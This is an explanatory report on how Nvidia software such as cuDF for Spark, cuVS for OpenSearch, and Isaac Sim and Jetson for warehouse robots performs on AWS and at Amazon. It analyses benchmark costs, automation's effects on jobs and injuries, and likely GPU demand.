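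Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reported that Amazon has optimized Ergo for its own chips. Amazon is doing for Trainium what Nvidia does for its GPUs with Nemotron. A Bedrock customer who chooses Ergo over Nemotron will probably use fewer Nvidia chips. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, noted that companies can also run Ergo on their own hardware. Much of that hardware is Nvidia's, so Ergo could increase the use of Nvidia chips outside AWS.

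### How cuDF speeds up Spark

Apache Spark is free software for processing tables too large for one computer, and Amazon EMR is the AWS service that runs it. Suppose a retailer wants total sales for each store from several years of receipts. Spark divides the receipts among many machines, and each machine totals its share by store. The machines then exchange these partial totals so that all the figures for one store are on the same machine.

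Spark plans these steps before running them, and Nvidia's cuDF plugin replaces each step it supports with a GPU version. The GPU loads a long column of sale amounts and works on thousands of them at once. Unsupported steps, including many functions that customers wrote themselves, still run on the CPU. Customers don't have to change their programs.

Amazon's claim of 3.7 times faster processing comes from a test in AWS's *GPU-accelerated Apache Spark with Amazon EMR and NVIDIA RTX PRO 4500*. AWS ran 103 standard business queries on 3 terabytes of data, using eight servers. It compared GPU servers, each with one RTX PRO 4500, against Graviton, Intel and AMD servers with the same number of virtual CPUs and amount of main memory.

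| | GPU servers | CPU servers |
|---|---|---|
| Time for all 103 queries | 4.7 minutes | 16.8 to 17.4 minutes |
| Cost per hour | $26.35 | $10.43 to $10.99 |
| Cost of the whole run | $2.06 | $2.93 to $3.18 |

The GPU run cost 31% less than the Graviton run, which is evidently the basis for Amazon's claim of "30% better price-performance". If Amazon means work per dollar, it understated the gain, because at a 31% lower cost the same money buys about 45% more work.

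The speedup varied widely between queries. The GPU servers cost about 2.5 times as much per hour, so they save money only on queries they run more than about 2.5 times as fast. On 28 of the 103 queries they were less than twice as fast, so those queries would have cost more on GPUs. The largest gains came on long queries that combine or add up big tables, one of which ran 11.4 times faster. A query that took under a second on CPUs was slower on GPUs because starting the GPU's work took longer than the work itself.

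The software version matters even more. AWS replaced EMR's bundled plugin with a newer version, which cut the running time by 36% to 38%. With the older version, the GPU servers would have been only about 2.3 times as fast, and the run would have cost about $3.26, more than on any of the CPU servers.

Faster CPU software would also reduce the GPUs' advantage. AWS Labs' *Apache Spark with NVIDIA RAPIDS GPU Acceleration Benchmarks* compares GPUs with Velox, software that makes Spark process data in batches on ordinary CPUs. If such software cut CPU time by about a third, the GPUs would still be faster but no longer cheaper. AWS recommends CPUs for clusters that must stay on all day, because customers pay the higher GPU rate even while the machines are idle.

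### How cuVS builds an index of similar items

To find similar items, such as photos or paragraphs, a program first turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. Similar items get similar lists. Comparing a new photo with a billion vectors one by one would take too long, so the database builds an index that links each vector to some of its closest neighbors. A search starts at one vector, moves to whichever neighbor is closest to the new photo, and continues until it can't get any closer.

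Searching this way is fast, but building the index requires an enormous number of comparisons. The comparisons are mostly independent, so a GPU can do many at once. Nvidia's cuVS software first makes a rough map that links neighbors, then removes the links that add little. Amazon OpenSearch, AWS's search service, converts the finished index for use by CPUs, which still handle the searches, and returns the GPU to a shared pool.

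Amazon claims 9 times faster indexing at a quarter of the cost. The closest published match is a test by Verma, Nolet and colleagues (2025) in *GPU-accelerated vector search in OpenSearch*. They indexed 10 million vectors of 768 numbers each on three Graviton servers, with and without three small GPU servers. Adding the GPU servers cut the time from 274 minutes to 29 and the cost from $11.04 to $2.94.

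Larger tests in AWS's *Build billion-scale vector databases in under an hour with GPU acceleration* gave similar or better results.

| Vectors | Time on CPUs alone | Time with GPUs | Cost on CPUs alone | Cost with GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8.5 hours | 37 minutes | $38 | $3 |
| 113 million | 28.7 hours | 4.5 hours | $712 | $122 |
| 1 billion | 31.9 hours | 2.8 hours | $1,118 | $110 |

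The billion-vector job took much longer than the hour in AWS's title. The first stage took 36 minutes, but AWS then spent more than two hours merging parts of the index to make searches faster. On the serverless version of OpenSearch, which adds machines automatically, GPUs made indexing only about 3.5 to 3.8 times faster because the system needs time to scale up.

Customers with small or rarely changing databases will gain little. OpenSearch uses the GPUs only when enough new data arrives, and faster indexing doesn't reduce the cost of ordinary searches. The saving also depends on sharing the GPUs. OpenSearchCon India's *GPU Vector Ingest* (2026) estimated that a customer who kept GPUs running all the time would pay 2.4 times as much as with CPUs alone, because the GPUs would sit idle more than 70% of the time.

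### A warehouse robot, from simulation to the floor

Proteus is a low, wheeled robot that Amazon introduced in 2022. It slides under carts of packages and carries them through areas where people work, so it has to recognize obstacles and stop safely.

Amazon can begin by building a digital copy of the warehouse in Omniverse, Nvidia's software for realistic 3D worlds. Nvidia reported that Amazon Robotics was using such copies to plan warehouses before building them. Engineers then put a virtual Proteus into Isaac Sim, a robot simulator built on Omniverse, which calculates what the robot's cameras and other sensors would detect. They can test a new layout or a near-collision thousands of times without blocking an aisle or hurting anyone.

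The simulator can also produce training data. In an example from NVIDIA, a robot often fails to detect a pallet jack, a hand-operated lifting cart, when boxes hide part of it. Photographing and labeling every combination of angle, lighting and clutter would take months, but developers can generate the images in the simulator instead. The correct labels come with the images because the computer placed every object in the scene.

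Amazon has used the method in its electronic device factories. It generates more than 50,000 images for each new product from the design files, and a robot arm trained only on artificial data picks up the product for inspection, according to NVIDIA's *Amazon Devices & Services Achieves Major Step Toward Zero-Touch Manufacturing*. Warehouses are harder because robots there encounter torn packaging, wet floors and unpredictable people, so engineers still need trials in real buildings.

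The last step is to copy the trained model to a computer on the robot, such as Nvidia's Jetson. Jetson turns camera images into decisions on the robot itself, so the robot can stop even if its wireless connection fails. In the device factories, a Jetson plans the arm's movements in fractions of a second, according to Hiverlab's *Amazon Devices & Services and NVIDIA*. In August 2025, Nvidia named Amazon Robotics among the first users of a newer version, Jetson Thor, but neither company said which warehouse robots would carry it.

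Amazon said in July 2025 that it had deployed its one millionth robot and had robots in more than 300 buildings. That total covers every kind of robot, including many simple machines that carry shelves along fixed grids, so it isn't a count of robots with Nvidia computers. At the same time, Amazon introduced DeepFleet, an AI model for directing robot traffic that it said would cut travel time by 10%. DeepFleet is Amazon's own model, so the 10% figure doesn't measure the benefit of Nvidia's tools.

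Development time is a more relevant measure. Amazon said in October 2025 that simulation had helped it develop Blue Jay, a multi-armed robot, in just over a year, compared with three years or more for earlier robots. But Business Insider reported in February 2026 that Amazon had already stopped the project, though it planned to reuse the technology. Simulation seems to have helped Amazon build a working robot sooner, but it didn't ensure that the robot was worth deploying.

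### Jobs and injuries in Amazon's warehouses

The New York Times reported in October 2025 on a goal in internal Amazon documents to automate 75% of the company's operations. Amazon's robotics team expected automation to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, and more than 600,000 by 2033, while selling about twice as many products. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected the view of one team, and that it was hiring 250,000 people for the holiday season.

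These are forecasts of jobs Amazon won't create, not plans for layoffs. According to the Times, Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, already employed about a quarter fewer people than it would have without its robots. Amazon says highly automated sites like Shreveport need 30% more employees in maintenance and engineering. Those jobs usually pay better, but they are a small part of a warehouse's workforce, too few to replace the packing and sorting jobs.

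The evidence on whether robots make Amazon's warehouses safer is mixed. The news organization Reveal found in 2020 that serious injuries were about 50% more common at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its others between 2016 and 2019. Amazon disputed that robots made the work more dangerous and later reported that its robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries than its other sites in 2022. A study by the management researchers Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiran Ravindran helps explain the disagreement. They found 40% fewer severe injuries at robotic warehouses but 77% more minor ones. Robots take over much of the walking and heavy lifting, but the remaining workers often repeat the same movements faster.

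If that explanation is right, the outcome depends heavily on how fast Amazon makes people work. A Senate committee's majority staff reported in December 2024 that Amazon had rejected changes its own researchers recommended to reduce injuries, partly out of concern for productivity. Amazon called the report misleading and said its injury rates had fallen substantially since 2019. Nvidia's simulator could help engineers avoid collisions and awkward reaches, but managers would still set the pace of work.

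### How much GPU demand these tools create

Of these products, Nemotron is the most likely to use the large GPUs among the planned 2 million. SageMaker customers have to rent GPUs to run Nemotron Ultra, and they need more to retrain it. The effect on GPU demand is less certain on Bedrock because AWS chooses the chip. Many customers who rent GPUs for Nemotron would rent them for another open model if Nemotron didn't exist, so only part of this demand is new.

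The data tools mostly use smaller GPUs that are not part of the plan. AWS tested Spark on the RTX PRO 4500, and OpenSearch's indexing can run on older, smaller chips. At the speed Verma and colleagues measured, a company that rebuilt an index of a billion vectors every day would use about six small GPUs full-time. A thousand such companies would need about 6,000, a number equal to 0.3% of the plan's 2 million GPUs.

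Spark could create more demand, because companies already run many Spark jobs on CPUs. NVIDIA's Project Aether tool helps them move existing EMR jobs to GPUs. Some of those jobs would move off Amazon's own Graviton processors, so AWS would be replacing a chip it designs with one it has to buy. AWS still has a reason to offer the option, because customers who want faster results could otherwise move their data to another cloud.

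Robotics needs GPUs for both simulation and training. Omniverse draws scenes by tracing rays of light, so simulation runs best on graphics-oriented GPUs, while training can use the larger Blackwell Ultra or Rubin chips. Jetson computers are separate from the 2 million GPUs. A Jetson Thor module cost about $3,000 at launch, so putting one in each of a million robots would cost $3 billion, only a little over 1% of the estimated $227 billion for the GPUs.

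The software probably matters more for keeping customers than for the number of chips it uses directly. Like CUDA, it leads companies to develop programs and habits that work best on Nvidia's hardware. But Spark and OpenSearch can run on either GPUs or CPUs, so a customer can switch back to CPUs without rewriting much. A company that has built its robots around Isaac and Jetson would find it much harder to leave, because it would have to replace the simulator, the onboard computers and much of the software that connects them.
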